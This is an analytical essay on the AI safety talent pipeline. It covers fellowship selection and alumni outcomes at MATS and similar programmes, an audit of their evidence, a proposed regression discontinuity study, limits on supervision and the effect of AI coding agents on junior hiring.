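Many people accept less money to work on AI safety because they think it is important. Hogarth's taskforce relied on this in 2023. Its progress report said, "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," according to Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive*. The same report said pay for machine learning researchers had ballooned.

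This makes pay a weaker signal of scarcity, whether it is high or low. Low pay at AISI does not show that researchers are plentiful, because its staff may be a small group who care unusually strongly about the work. Doubling the pay might not attract many more. Suppose 100 experienced researchers would join a government institute for £145,000, and everyone else with their skills wants at least £1 million. Raising salaries to £290,000 would cost the institute an extra £14.5 million a year and attract nobody new. Convincing more people that the work matters could bring in some of the others at the existing salary.

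But not everyone at AISI gives up money to work there. A postdoctoral researcher at a British university might earn £40,000 to £50,000, so even the bottom of AISI's 2023 range would be a large raise. The pay itself can therefore attract academics, while researchers at AI labs would come only for the mission. If AISI raised its pay, the effect on the size of the field would depend on which group responded.

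The weak job market for young programmers is another reason to be cautious in interpreting long queues for junior posts. Some of the people now applying to safety fellowships might have taken ordinary software jobs if companies had been hiring more graduates. They could still add to the field, since many would otherwise have worked on something else or been unemployed. A funder may even recruit them more cheaply than in a strong market.

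However, people who apply because other jobs are scarce may stop applying when those jobs return. In that case, the number of applicants in 2026 would not show that junior researchers will always be easy to find at the same pay. MATS cut its stipend after surveying people who had taken part by 2023, so at least some of the willingness to work for little money predates the worst of that job market. To find out how many people are applying because other jobs are scarce, a programme could ask applicants what other offers they have, then check two or three years later whether those who had none have stayed in AI safety.

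## Whether training programmes bring in people who would not have come

Most fellowships report how many of their alumni now work on AI safety, but that figure doesn't show how many would have done so anyway. MATS publishes more about its applicants and alumni than most programmes do, so it is the best place to look for clues.

### How a MATS fellowship works

MATS pairs people who want to do AI safety research with established researchers, who volunteer as mentors. Fellows in the summer 2026 cohort worked for 12 weeks in Berkeley, London or remotely. MATS gave each of them a $15,000 stipend, a $12,000 computing budget, housing and meals. In autumn 2026 it moved to three cohorts a year, each with its own application round.

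Applicants for summer 2026 went through three stages. They first described their experience and motivation and chose research tracks, and a language model screened out those who clearly fell short. A language model then scored the rest. The best of these applied to particular mentors, who tested or interviewed some of them and ranked the ones they wanted. The numbers come from MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*

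| Point reached | Applicants | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

The 63 people whom mentors ranked but MATS did not admit went on a waiting list.

In the empirical track, which is by far the largest, the second-stage score was

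score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills.

MATS multiplied the research rating by 1 if an applicant's experience closely matched the projects they had applied for, by 0.85 if it came from a neighbouring area, and by 0.60 if it was distant. Two applicants who each earned 3 for research could get 1.5 points or 0.9 depending on the match, a large gap when the average total was about 1.6.

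This is reasonable if mentors need someone who can start at once. But it works against applicants such as a physicist who has never worked on the subject, and they are the most likely to be net additions. Other parts of the process also favour people who already have ties to the field. MATS (2026) found that a reference from someone at an AI safety organisation predicted selection better than any other type of reference. About 26% of the applicants had applied before, and mentors ranked 15% of them, compared with 6% of first-time applicants, according to MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* Someone who applies twice to the same fellowship will probably keep trying to enter the field.

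### What the alumni say

In 2024, MATS surveyed people from its first four cohorts, and 72 (46%) replied. Of those who replied, 78% were working on alignment, with 49% in a job or internship and 29% doing independent research, some of them presumably on short grants.

Of about 157 alumni, 56 said they worked on alignment. The true share was therefore between 36%, if none of the people who did not reply worked on alignment, and 90%, if all of them did. It is probably nearer the top of this range, because MATS now says that 80% of everyone who graduated before 2025 works directly in AI safety or security.

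The 2025 survey had 123 respondents, but MATS gives no response rate in its analysis and advises reading the results as an upper limit. That is good advice. In the most recent cohort, 94% of respondents supposedly worked at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a frontier lab, so the categories must overlap or contain errors. The answers about how MATS had helped are more useful. Respondents most often cited better research or technical skills (32 mentions), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). Skills make a person more productive wherever they work, whereas a CV line or a reference may only help someone get a job ahead of another applicant.

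A smaller follow-up shows that finding a job after training can be hard. MATS contacted 18 people about five months after they had finished an extended fellowship in July 2024. Eleven were working full time on AI safety, but only one had a job at a technical safety organisation, and six were independent researchers. Three had no work. MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to join a frontier lab and did.

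These surveys provide no way to check what would have happened without MATS. MATS came closest when it asked the 63 scholars who began in winter 2023–24 what they would most likely have done that winter if the programme had not existed.

| Most likely alternative | Share of scholars |
|---|---|
| Independent alignment research without a mentor | 24% |
| A job at a technology company outside alignment | 21% |
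| Alignment research with a mentor | 13% |
| Taking classes | 13% |

At least 37% would therefore have been doing alignment research anyway. MATS did not add them to the field that winter, though it may have made their research much better. The 21% who would have been at technology companies look like additions, but some of them might have applied to a different fellowship six months later. The answers also don't show who would have stayed in the field. An independent researcher without a mentor or a salary could easily have given up by the summer, in which case MATS kept them in the field.

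#### Why willingness to attend unpaid matters

In the 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. People willing to do full-time research unpaid are probably already very committed to AI safety, and committed people are the most likely to enter the field by another route. If MATS selects such people, a high share of its alumni will work on AI safety even if the fellowship has no effect on their careers.

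Suppose two programmes each train 100 people.

| Programme | Would enter the field anyway | Enter after training | Placement rate | People added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admits committed applicants | 70 | 80 | 80% | 10 |
| Admits outsiders | 5 | 25 | 25% | 20 |

The first programme advertises a placement rate more than three times the second's but adds half as many people as the second, so a funder who ranked them by placement rate would choose the wrong one.

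The 30% is only suggestive, though, because ten weeks without pay is a much smaller sacrifice than several years of unpaid research. And 70% of respondents did want a stipend. One alumnus wrote that they probably would not have gone into technical research without MATS, and wasn't sure the change was for the better.

### What other programmes report

Chris Clay, a researcher studying where fellows end up, reviewed 647 profiles of participants and alumni from nine fellowships, including MATS and the Centre for the Governance of AI's fellowship. Of these people, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. If every programme counts each of its alumni once, the 647 people will appear at least 786 times in the combined totals. A funder who adds up the placements that several programmes report will also count some people more than once.

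Some people do more than one programme. Among MATS alumni, 15% had done an earlier fellowship and 7% did a later one. Among alumni of ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, 10% had done an earlier one and 20% did a later one, so ERA is more often an early step than MATS is.

Clay found that only 12.4% of the whole group had done a fellowship beforehand, and took this to mean that fellowships mostly recruit from outside the usual route. That may be too optimistic, because a person can spend two years in a university safety group, take an online course and write a thesis on interpretability without doing a fellowship. Clay also estimated that about 30 of the fellows, or 4.5%, worked at frontier labs but not on explicit safety teams. He classified people partly by eye and regards his career figures as a rough guide. He asked others to estimate how many people would have entered the field without a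 fellowship, but did not suggest a method.

The summer 2026 round of ARENA, a five-week London course on machine learning skills for safety research, shows how a placement figure can mislead. ARENA had 571 applicants, and 26 finished the course. Six of them had full-time AI safety jobs lined up by the end, but all six had received their offers before the course began. Eight of the 26 had come from AI safety work or another fellowship. ARENA advertises mainly in places where people already know about AI safety, and it selects for those likely to pursue it.

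ARENA was open about all of this, and some of its other evidence is more encouraging. Participants included doctoral students and postdocs who hoped to leave other fields, with expertise ranging from epidemiology to particle physics. Two people were in hiring processes that began because they attended the course. On average, participants thought it would have taken them 9.6 weeks to learn the material alone, which would mean the course saved them about a month.

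Two programmes give much less detail. LASR Labs, which runs a 13-week research programme in London, says in a recruitment post that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, but doesn't say how many alumni that covers or how it found out. BlueDot Impact, which teaches courses of 25 to 40 hours, says that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months. If that rate applied to all of its more than 10,000 alumni, over 2,500 people would have found such roles, more than twice the estimated number of FTEs in the whole field in 2025. So either many of these roles are outside AI safety, or the rate applies only to some graduates.

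ML4Good runs eight-day residential bootcamps, which each cost about €30,000 and take around 20 of 130 to 150 applicants. If only one of those 20 participants were a net addition to the field, adding that person would have cost about €30,000. This would still be cheap compared with a year of a researcher's salary, so a low success rate doesn't necessarily make a short programme a bad investment.

#### An outside assessment of AI Safety Camp

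AI Safety Camp puts people into small teams that work on a project for a few weeks under a research lead. Its organisers commissioned Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, the most serious published attempt to estimate how many researchers one of these programmes adds. Arb searched for what 101 attendees from three of the camps had published before and after taking part.

| Method | Converted | Rate |
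|---|---|---|
| First publication on AI or AI safety came after the camp | 21 of 101 | 20.8% |
| The same, leaving out people with earlier research experience in AI or related fields | 8 of 101 | 7.9% |
| Survey respondents who called the camp pivotal | 4 of 24 | 16.7% |
| The same four people, assuming the camp changed nobody who did not reply | 4 of 249 | 1.6% |

Arb considered 7.9% the most reasonable of these and settled on a range of 5% to 10%. With about 100 participants a year and an annual budget of $60,000 to $300,000, each added researcher would cost between $6,000 and $60,000.

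The 7.9% could be too high or too low. Some of the eight people would probably have entered the field anyway, since the camp attracts people who are already interested. But Arb left out anyone with AI research experience, even though a machine learning researcher who switches to safety is new to the field. Because Arb looked at publications, it also missed engineers and policy staff who don't publish. Holton and Yagudin, who wrote the assessment, disclosed that Arb's directors had attended the camp.

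Arb gives Fabien Roger, then at Redwood Research, as a typical example of someone whose career the camp plausibly changed. His later move to Anthropic was a transfer within the field. If Arb's assessment is right, the camp had brought him into the field some years earlier, on a tiny budget.

### The audit and the reply from MATS

The 2026 audit covered 17 programmes, including MATS, ARENA, LASR Labs, BlueDot Impact, AI Safety Camp and the Anthropic Fellows Program. The auditor was an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety and had no stake in any of the programmes. She used AI to find their claims about their results and checked each figure against the original page.

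| What the programme had published | Programmes out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group or follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| The full cost per outcome | 1 |
| A response rate for the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Caveats beside its main figure | 2 |

She estimated that at least $70 million had gone into such programmes. She thought it understandable that they had not been evaluated, since most are small and their staff have neither the time nor the training to do it. But every programme scores its applicants, records their contact details and turns most of them away, so each already has a comparison group that it has never used.

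She also noticed that the programmes with the most money tended to publish the fewest details, whereas AI Safety Camp, with one of the smallest budgets, paid for an outside assessment and published all of it. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the camp commissioned the assessment because it was struggling to raise money, and that better-funded programmes had less reason to commission one. His explanation fits the pattern quite well, but it also means that funders have not been asking for this evidence.

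Kidd's main defence was that MATS exists to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and that not all of them need to be people who would otherwise have stayed out. MATS deliberately picks the strongest applicants. If they had a better offer, such as a job at METR or AISI, they would presumably take it, because MATS pays less and is less prestigious. This is a reasonable argument that fellows have no better option when they join, but it doesn't show that they would still have been without a safety job a year later.

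The 2024 survey allows a rough estimate of how much research time MATS adds by speeding up careers. Of the alumni, 10% said that MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. If their careers moved forward by similar amounts, say nine months for the first group and three and a half for the second, the average gain across all alumni would be about 1.4 months. A cohort of 120 would then gain 14 person-years, about as much as three newcomers would add if each stayed for five years.

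That is worth having, but it would be a small gain from 120 fellowships. So the case that MATS enlarges the field depends mostly on people who would otherwise never have entered it, or on those who went on to create jobs for others. Kidd cited Marius Hobbhahn's view that Apollo would not exist without MATS. Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus thought his research agenda would probably have come about without MATS, but more than a year later.

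Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS in depth several times without publishing the results. He thought its grantmakers might judge a programme better than an independent evaluator who did not know the field, although he would welcome a capable independent team. Several readers disagreed, and one said that choosing good grants is a different skill from measuring what a programme causes. Other funders cannot use Coefficient Giving's unpublished reports, however good they may be. Unless its staff followed up rejected applicants, they would have found it as hard as everyone else to know what fellows would have done without MATS.

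The audit quickly led ML4Good to publish an impact assessment that it had previously used only for a funding application. The published version gives a response rate and a full cost per outcome. ML4Good also said it would aim to compare its next cohort with rejected applicants.

### Comparing applicants on either side of the cutoff

The auditor proposed a way to estimate how many fellows would have entered the field anyway. A programme that admits 60 people from a long ranked list rejects the person in 61st place, who is probably about as good as the person in 60th. If many more of the people just above the cutoff than just below it are working on AI safety 18 months later, the programme is a likely reason. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design and have used it to study research grants and a start-up accelerator.

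The researchers would begin by choosing the outcome and publishing their plan. The auditor suggested full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, with publications as a second measure. A shorter wait would miss people who are still looking for work, like the three whom MATS found without jobs after five months. Publications take even longer. Of the 87 alumni whose latest cohort was the ninth, 12 had published after about six months, compared with 26 of 42 from the sixth after about two years, according to MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?*

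Next, the programme would supply old application scores, with names removed from the analysis. It would need either the applicants' consent or a documented legal reason to use their data. Someone who did not know which applicants had been admitted would then look up what each was doing, mostly from LinkedIn and conference proceedings. This is manageable, since Clay checked more than 600 profiles largely on his own.

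Finally, the researchers would compare the two sides. Some people decline their offers and others get in from the waiting list, so they would divide the difference in outcomes by the difference in attendance:

effect = difference in share working on AI safety / difference in share who attended.

Suppose 72% of applicants just above the admission cutoff and 60% of those just below it are working on AI safety after 18 months. If 90% of the first group and 10% of the second attended the programme, dividing the 12-point difference in outcomes by the 80-point difference in attendance gives an effect of 15 percentage points. Out of every 100 marginal fellows, 15 are working on AI safety who would not have been without the programme.

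#### Finding the cutoff at MATS

The method assumes that applicants just above and just below the admission cutoff are similar, and MATS has some evidence that they are. Information from applications explained only 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows in three successive cohorts. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* concludes that finely ranking the top fifth of applicants is largely guesswork. But mentors could rate only the people they had admitted, so this doesn't prove that the rejected applicants were just as good.

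MATS's second-stage score determines which applicants reach the mentors, but it matters much less after that. In MATS's *B6 — How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?*, mentors ranked 38% of applicants in the top tenth by score, 2% of those in the fourth-lowest tenth, and 19% of those in the lowest tenth. MATS interprets these results as showing a floor below which almost nobody succeeds, but the 19% in the lowest tenth doesn't fit that, so it is hard to say where the floor would be.

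A study could use the earlier cutoff, which separated applicants who reached the mentors from those who did not. But passing it raised a marginal applicant's chance of a place by perhaps 19 percentage points at most, so the comparison would heavily dilute any effect of the fellowship. The study would need about 28 times as many people as it would if passing the cutoff guaranteed a place.

The mentors' own lists are a better choice. Within each list, researchers could compare the last people to receive offers with the first on the waiting list. MATS could also fill late vacancies by drawing lots among candidates whom the mentor considered equally good. No mentor would have to take a fellow they didn't want, and the comparison would be as good as a small randomised trial.

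#### How many people the study would need

For a simple comparison of two equal groups, the number needed in each is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²,

where p is the share of admitted applicants who are working on AI safety after 18 months and q is the share of near misses. The 7.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. If half the near misses enter the field anyway, the numbers are as follows.

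| True difference | Needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 30 percentage points | 36 |
| 20 percentage points | 90 |
| 10 percentage points | 384 |
| 5 percentage points | 1,560 |

The summer 2026 cohort of MATS has 126 people with offers and 63 on the waiting list. The smallest difference that a comparison of these two groups could reliably detect is about 21 percentage points. With three cohorts of that size, it would be about 12. But the person at the top of a mentor's list may be much stronger than anyone on the waiting list, so the fairest comparison would leave out some of the 126.

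A full regression discontinuity design needs more people, because it also has to separate the effect of admission from the effect of having a higher score. If scores are evenly spread and the cutoff falls in the middle, the numbers in the table quadruple, so detecting a 20-point effect would take about 360 people on each side. No single programme has that many applicants near its cutoff in one round, and ARENA and LASR, with a few dozen places between them, would never reach that number alone. The auditor therefore wanted several programmes to pool their data, which would show the average effect across them but little about any one programme.

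A small study could still be useful if its readers understood how imprecise it was. With 60 people on each side, researchers would detect a true 10-point effect only about one time in five, so a funder would be making a serious mistake to treat a failure to detect an effect as proof that the programme had failed. But because the margin of error would be about 18 points either way, a measured difference of 10 points would make it very unlikely that most marginal fellows owe their careers to the programme.

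### Objections to the study

Some people who run programmes think that a few participants account for most of the benefit. In its review of summer 2023, MATS thought it plausible that the top one to five scholars produced most of the programme's impact. Someone from ML4Good said that its bootcamps were mainly for the best three participants, and that the fifteenth applicant versus the sixteenth was the wrong comparison to make.

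The auditor replied that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the programme may change more careers near the cutoff. Either view could be true, and the study would not show which. The study would help a funder decide whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60, but not whether a programme should exist.

The long tail of exceptional researchers matters less in a headcount, because each of them counts once, like anyone else. But if a fellowship leads one person to start an organisation that hires 30 newcomers, a study of individual careers would record only one success. To estimate the fellowship's full effect, researchers would have to trace founders separately and ask whether someone else might have started a similar organisation.

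ML4Good also objected that its cutoff is not arbitrary. If only 15 of 100 applicants meet its fixed standard, it may run a bootcamp for 15 even though it has room for 25. The method still works with a fixed standard as long as applicants just above and just below it are similar, and the person who raised the objection agreed that they usually are. It would fail if staff raised the scores of people they wanted to admit, which researchers can check for by looking for a suspicious cluster of scores just above the cutoff.

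Rejected applicants who join another programme are a bigger problem. Suppose 90% of those admitted to MATS attend, and 30% of the near misses get equally good training at LASR or elsewhere. A true effect of 20 points would then show up as a difference of only 12 points between the groups, and the simple comparison would need about 260 people in each group, instead of 90, to detect it. Rejected applicants who reapply and get into a later MATS cohort cause the same problem.

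Researchers can correct for other training by recording all that each person received, but whether the correction is useful depends on what a funder wants to know. A funder considering one more place at MATS may not want it, because the place matters less to someone who narrowly missed it if they can go to LASR instead. However, that person may take a LASR place from somebody else, who may then give up. If LASR is full, the extra place at MATS frees one at LASR and eventually helps someone who was not in the study.

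The study would also overstate how many people the fellowship adds if applicants compete for the same jobs. Suppose 60 people just above the line and 60 just below it compete for 60 posts. Without the fellowship, employers would hire 30 from each group. With it, they prefer the fellows, and hire 45 of them and 15 of the others. The study would find a difference of 50 percentage points, although 60 people would be hired either way.

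To rule this out, someone has to ask employers whom they would have hired if the fellow had not applied, and whether they would have left the post empty. The auditor found only one organisation that came close to doing so, 80,000 Hours, which reported 15 cases where an employer hired someone from its headhunting service whom the employer had not otherwise been considering. These cases don't show that the employers would have failed to find someone else just as good. Asking the hiring manager on the day the offer goes out would take almost no effort, and programmes could start with their next cohort.

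## Whether employers can take in the newcomers

A person who finishes a fellowship still needs an employer or a grant, and usually a supervisor. In 2026, fellowships were training far more people than the field had been taking in. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Żurek, 2026), a review of about three years of writing on hiring, puts the number of fellows finishing that year at 2,000 to 2,500. That is about twice the 2025 headcount of 1,100 FTEs. The field needed roughly 875 entrants over three years, or 290 a year, to reach that headcount. At that rate, it would need seven to nine years to take in as many people as finished fellowships in 2026.

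Some of these fellows will have done another fellowship before. About one in eight of the alumni in Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* had. At that rate, 1,750 to 2,200 of the 2026 fellows would be on their first. The true number of first-time fellows is probably lower, because Clay relied on LinkedIn, where people often leave out less competitive programmes. Clay also estimated, very roughly, that 80% of alumni were still working in AI safety. If the same were true of the first-time fellows of 2026, at least 1,400 of them would need work in the field, which employed fewer people than that in 2025. Żurek doubts that the 80% figure would hold for short or remote programmes.

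Fellowships can also make the field look bigger while they last. If each one takes three months of full-time work, 2,000 to 2,500 fellows do as much work in a year as 500 to 625 FTEs. Adding those FTEs to the 2025 headcount would raise it by about half, but the increase would disappear if the fellowships closed and nobody hired the fellows.

Żurek found that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. The share of people who get into at least one fellowship can be higher, because one person can apply to several. If 1,000 people all apply to the same five fellowships, each with 30 places, and no one is accepted twice, every fellowship accepts 3% of its applicants but 15% of the people get in.

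Many fellowships take fewer people than they have room for. Extra places at these programmes would add nobody unless the staff lowered their standards or got better at choosing. Żurek thinks the staff miss promising people because they receive thousands of applications and have little time for each.

The people who are hardest to find tend to be those who enable others to be hired or funded. Żurek lists senior researchers, research managers, heads of operations and grantmakers. A nonprofit without a head of operations may be unable to take on several researchers even if it has the money to pay them. Fellows without an employer could work independently on a grant, but few people make such grants. Julian Hazell, who has since left Coefficient Giving for the Astralis Foundation, counts only 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers worldwide and says they often pass up promising opportunities for lack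 of time.

The shortage of grantmakers may be the easiest to fix, because funders often hire people early in their careers. Longview Philanthropy went from 4 grantmakers to 10 in a year, and Coefficient Giving's technical safety team tripled in the same time.

Żurek had been around the field for only four months when she published the review, and she warns that much of her material came from a few organisations, especially MATS and Coefficient Giving. She found almost nothing public about hiring needs in governance, and only anecdotes about a shortage of leaders.

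### What employers told MATS

The most detailed evidence on supervision comes from 23 interviews that John Teichman conducted for MATS in the last quarter of 2025. He spoke to founders, team leads and programme leads at labs, nonprofits, companies, think tanks, government bodies and funders. Technical employers told him they had too few senior people to supervise new hires. A senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before the quality of the work suffers. Even employers with money to spend therefore waited for people who could work almost alone from the start.

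Employers with so little time for supervision are especially keen to avoid bad hires. They preferred candidates they had worked with themselves, or whom a known safety researcher strongly recommended. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references, because professors tend to call all their students brilliant. This favours transfers and former fellows over outsiders. Fellowships are therefore useful to employers partly because they show how candidates work before they are hired.

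Frontier labs often have their own engineers build safety methods into products, since those engineers already know the company's systems. Fellows from outside have little chance of getting these jobs. The engineers who move into safety work still add to the field.

Some larger organisations did have senior people with time to supervise, but internal rules on headcount stopped them from hiring.

Job adverts broadly fit what the employers said. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 open jobs at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June. Only 6% were clearly open to people early in their careers, while 46% had explicitly senior titles. Most of the others did not indicate a level of seniority. The count has no named author and includes operations jobs as well as research. It would also miss juniors hired straight from a fellowship without an advert.

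The interviews are good evidence of how employers see the problem, but MATS chose whom to interview and has an interest in hearing that employers value fellowships and mentors' references. Żurek drew on the same interviews, so her review is not independent evidence.

### How fast supervision lets the field grow

Suppose each senior researcher can supervise k juniors, and a junior takes y years to become senior. A field with S senior people can then support kS juniors. After y years those juniors are senior themselves, and the field has S + kS = (1 + k)S senior people. The number of senior people therefore multiplies by 1 + k every y years, which gives

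annual growth = (1 + k)^(1/y) − 1.

If the junior places stay full, the number of juniors grows at the same rate, and so does the whole field.

| Juniors per senior person (k) | 3 years to become senior | 4 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% a year | 19% | 15% |
| 2 | 44% | 32% | 25% |
| 3 | 59% | 41% | 32% |

If k = 2 and y = 4, the 600 technical FTEs of 2025 would consist of 200 senior people and 400 juniors. The field would grow by 32% a year and take in about 190 newcomers in the first year. If it took in 1,000 fellows instead, each senior person would have seven juniors to supervise.

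The evidence for the real values of k and y is rough. Some people who were new to the field in 2022 or 2023 were leading organisations by 2026, which suggests three or four years for the fastest. According to *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, MATS places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort, or 1.2 fellows per mentor. Those mentors volunteer on top of their own jobs, so someone who supervised as their main job could presumably manage more.

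Technical staff grew by about 26% a year between 2022 and 2025. The model gives roughly that rate with k = 1 and y = 3, or with k = 2 and y = 5. A limit on supervision could therefore explain that growth rate, but so could a shortage of money.

The table also overstates growth, because some senior people don't supervise anyone and some juniors leave. If half of the senior people supervise, and 80% of juniors stay long enough to become senior, a k of 2 falls to 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8. With four years of training, growth drops from 32% a year to 16%, even if no senior people leave.

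A funder can get around the limit by paying for supervisors from other fields. Żurek points out that a good research manager does not have to be a great researcher. If ten people who had run software teams or university labs each took on two juniors, they would open 20 places almost at once. Training ten supervisors from scratch would take years and use up existing supervisors' time.

### When moving a senior person opens junior places

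When a senior researcher changes employer, the move can alter how many juniors the field has room for:

change in junior places = places in the new job − places in the old job + old places that someone else takes over.

| Move | New places | Old places | Taken over | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lab researcher who supervised nobody starts a team at a nonprofit | 3 | 0 | 0 | +3 |
| A team lead moves, and a deputy takes over the old team | 2 | 3 | 3 | +2 |
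| A team lead moves, and the old employer closes the team | 2 | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| A nonprofit's research lead takes a lab job with no supervision | 0 | 3 | 1 | −2 |

The new employer gains the same person and the same two places in the second and third moves. The moves differ in whether the old employer has a deputy ready to lead. A large team is more likely to have one, so hiring from a large team will usually do less harm than hiring the only senior person at a small nonprofit.

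When a senior researcher stops supervising, the loss to the field grows over time. Suppose each senior researcher supervises two juniors at a time (k = 2), juniors become senior after four years (y = 4), and one senior researcher stops supervising for good. At first the field has two fewer juniors. Four years later, those two would have been senior, with four juniors between them, and the original researcher would have taken on another two. The field is then eight people smaller than it would have been. The loss would be smaller if the juniors could find other supervisors, or if their employer could not have paid for them anyway.

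Moving a researcher can help juniors most when a headcount limit stops the researcher from supervising at their current employer. If they leave a large lab for a nonprofit with money to hire juniors, the lab loses a researcher but no junior places. A move from a nonprofit to a large lab can close a whole team at the nonprofit. Resolution was reluctant to take people who needed much mentoring, so its founding probably opened few junior places at first. Its early effect on juniors therefore depends mostly on how many junior places AISI and Timaeus kept.

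### Whether AI agents reduce the demand for juniors

The employers Teichman interviewed expected AI to make junior people less useful. Some teams at frontier labs said AI had completely changed how they worked within three years, and they were starting to use agents that build whole software features. Senior engineers got more out of these tools because they noticed badly designed code and corrected it. Junior engineers often accepted such code, which someone later had to rewrite.

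Employers expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors to write code and run experiments, and more people with research taste, meaning good judgment about which projects are worth doing. A reader asked how well a similar MATS report from 2024 had held up. Teichman replied that MATS had not formally checked, but that the report's predictions seemed to point in the right direction.

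The best causal evidence comes from ordinary software teams. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, studied 5,414 companies that could buy GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, from January 2023. Large companies tend to buy such tools when an existing software contract comes up for review, and they had set those dates before Copilot existed. Raymond and Dillon could therefore compare companies with early and late reviews, with little risk that any difference arose because fast-growing companies adopt AI sooner.

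A year after the review, companies that had adopted Copilot because of it were hiring 29% fewer technical staff per quarter. They hired about 40% fewer junior software engineers, but no fewer experienced ones. Junior hiring did not clearly fall in technical jobs that involved less coding. The experienced engineers they hired had about 1.3 more years of experience than before.

These data end in June 2025, when Copilot mainly suggested code and answered questions, so they provide little evidence about agents that work alone for hours. More recent payroll data support the same conclusion. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that by June 2026 employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in jobs highly exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in other jobs. The gap had been 15% a year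 earlier and came mostly from reduced hiring. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues say they can't tell how much of the gap AI caused, and it shrinks when they account for education.

Both studies fit the employers' forecast, but no one seems to have measured how agents have changed the demand for junior safety researchers. Juniors who mostly code other people's experiments do work much like that of the software engineers whom companies stopped hiring, unlike juniors who interview officials or decide what an evaluation should test. Safety employers' budgets may also grow each year, which could let them hire more juniors in total even if each project needed fewer.

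Agents could also change k and y. If agents help juniors find their own mistakes, a senior person can supervise more juniors. But if agents do the work that made juniors worth hiring, senior people may prefer to supervise agents.

Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, analyse this second possibility. In their model, juniors pay for their training by doing simple tasks, which AI can increasingly do instead. Whether training survives depends on a ratio:

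value of a trained person working with AI / value of what AI produces alone.

Training stays at least as profitable as it was before AI if the value of a trained researcher's work with AI is more than e (about 2.72) times the value of what AI produces alone. Suppose a trained researcher with AI produces work worth $600,000 a year and AI alone produces $150,000. The ratio is 4, so training is at least as profitable as before. If better AI raises these figures to $700,000 and $300,000, the ratio falls to 2.3. Training then gets shorter, and further advances in AI could end it.

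AI safety differs from the model because philanthropists pay for much of the training. Fellows receive a stipend, but MATS mentors are unpaid and get, among other things, help with their research. If AI agents become more helpful than fellows, fewer mentors may volunteer. A funder could then pay mentors, which would be expensive but might prevent a shortage of senior people a few years later.

### How to tell whether a post would have stayed empty

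Employers' own records could show whether more trained people lead to more hires. The 2026 audit proposes several measures that would be easy to collect, but its author had seen no public results from any of them.

| Measure | Sign that the post would have stayed empty | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to fill | Months pass without an acceptable candidate | A slow hiring process |
| Re-advertised posts | A search ends without a hire and the employer starts again | Adverts that stay open all year |
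| Applicants per hire | Hardly any applicants meet the standard | Counting everyone who applies |
| Second choice | The employer had no acceptable runner-up | Managers who exaggerate how much better their choice was |

Raymond and Dillon show how to use the first measure. Companies that adopted Copilot advertised fewer technical jobs but took no longer to fill them. If they had struggled to find people, the jobs would have stayed open longer, so it is more likely that they wanted fewer people.

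A funder could apply the same reasoning to fellowships. If the number of fellows doubles and junior posts fill faster, but employers hire no more people than before, the extra training has mostly sped up hiring. If posts that used to stay empty now fill, the training has probably added researchers.

The number of applicants is the easiest of these figures to misread. According to Żurek, jobs in operations and programme management often attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom the employer would hire. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* for late 2025 reports more weak applicants from its job board than in 2024, although people from the board made up about 21% of the top candidates at 45 organisations. A better measure is how many applicants pass the skills test for each person hired.

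Asking employers what a hire is worth is also a poor test, because they can value their last hire very highly and still have no room for another. *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value* (80,000 Hours, 2018) discussed surveys of organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. The typical leader would have given up several hundred thousand dollars in donations to keep a recent junior hire, and millions to keep a senior one. Yet all these organisations together had hired only about 30 to 50 people in the past year.

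Of the published figures, the 15 hires made through 80,000 Hours' headhunting service come closest to a real test. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) claimed that these roles probably wouldn't have been filled otherwise, but its only evidence was that the employers had not found these people by any other route.

These cases were also a small share of the service's work. It had run 491 searches since 2023. It knew of 24 placements, about one for every 20 searches, where it had some influence on whom the employer found. It may not have heard about every hire. By 2026 it had helped place more than 40 people since the start of 2025, according to 80,000 Hours' job advert *Headhunting Associate / Specialist*.

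In another 2026 advert, 80,000 Hours wrote that roughly half the people hired for the roles it searched for were never in its database. Employers evidently have other ways to find people, so many of the 15 posts might have gone to somebody else without the service. In mid-2025 a shortage of worthwhile roles to search for limited the service, but in 2026 its biggest constraint was the breadth and quality of its data on candidates.

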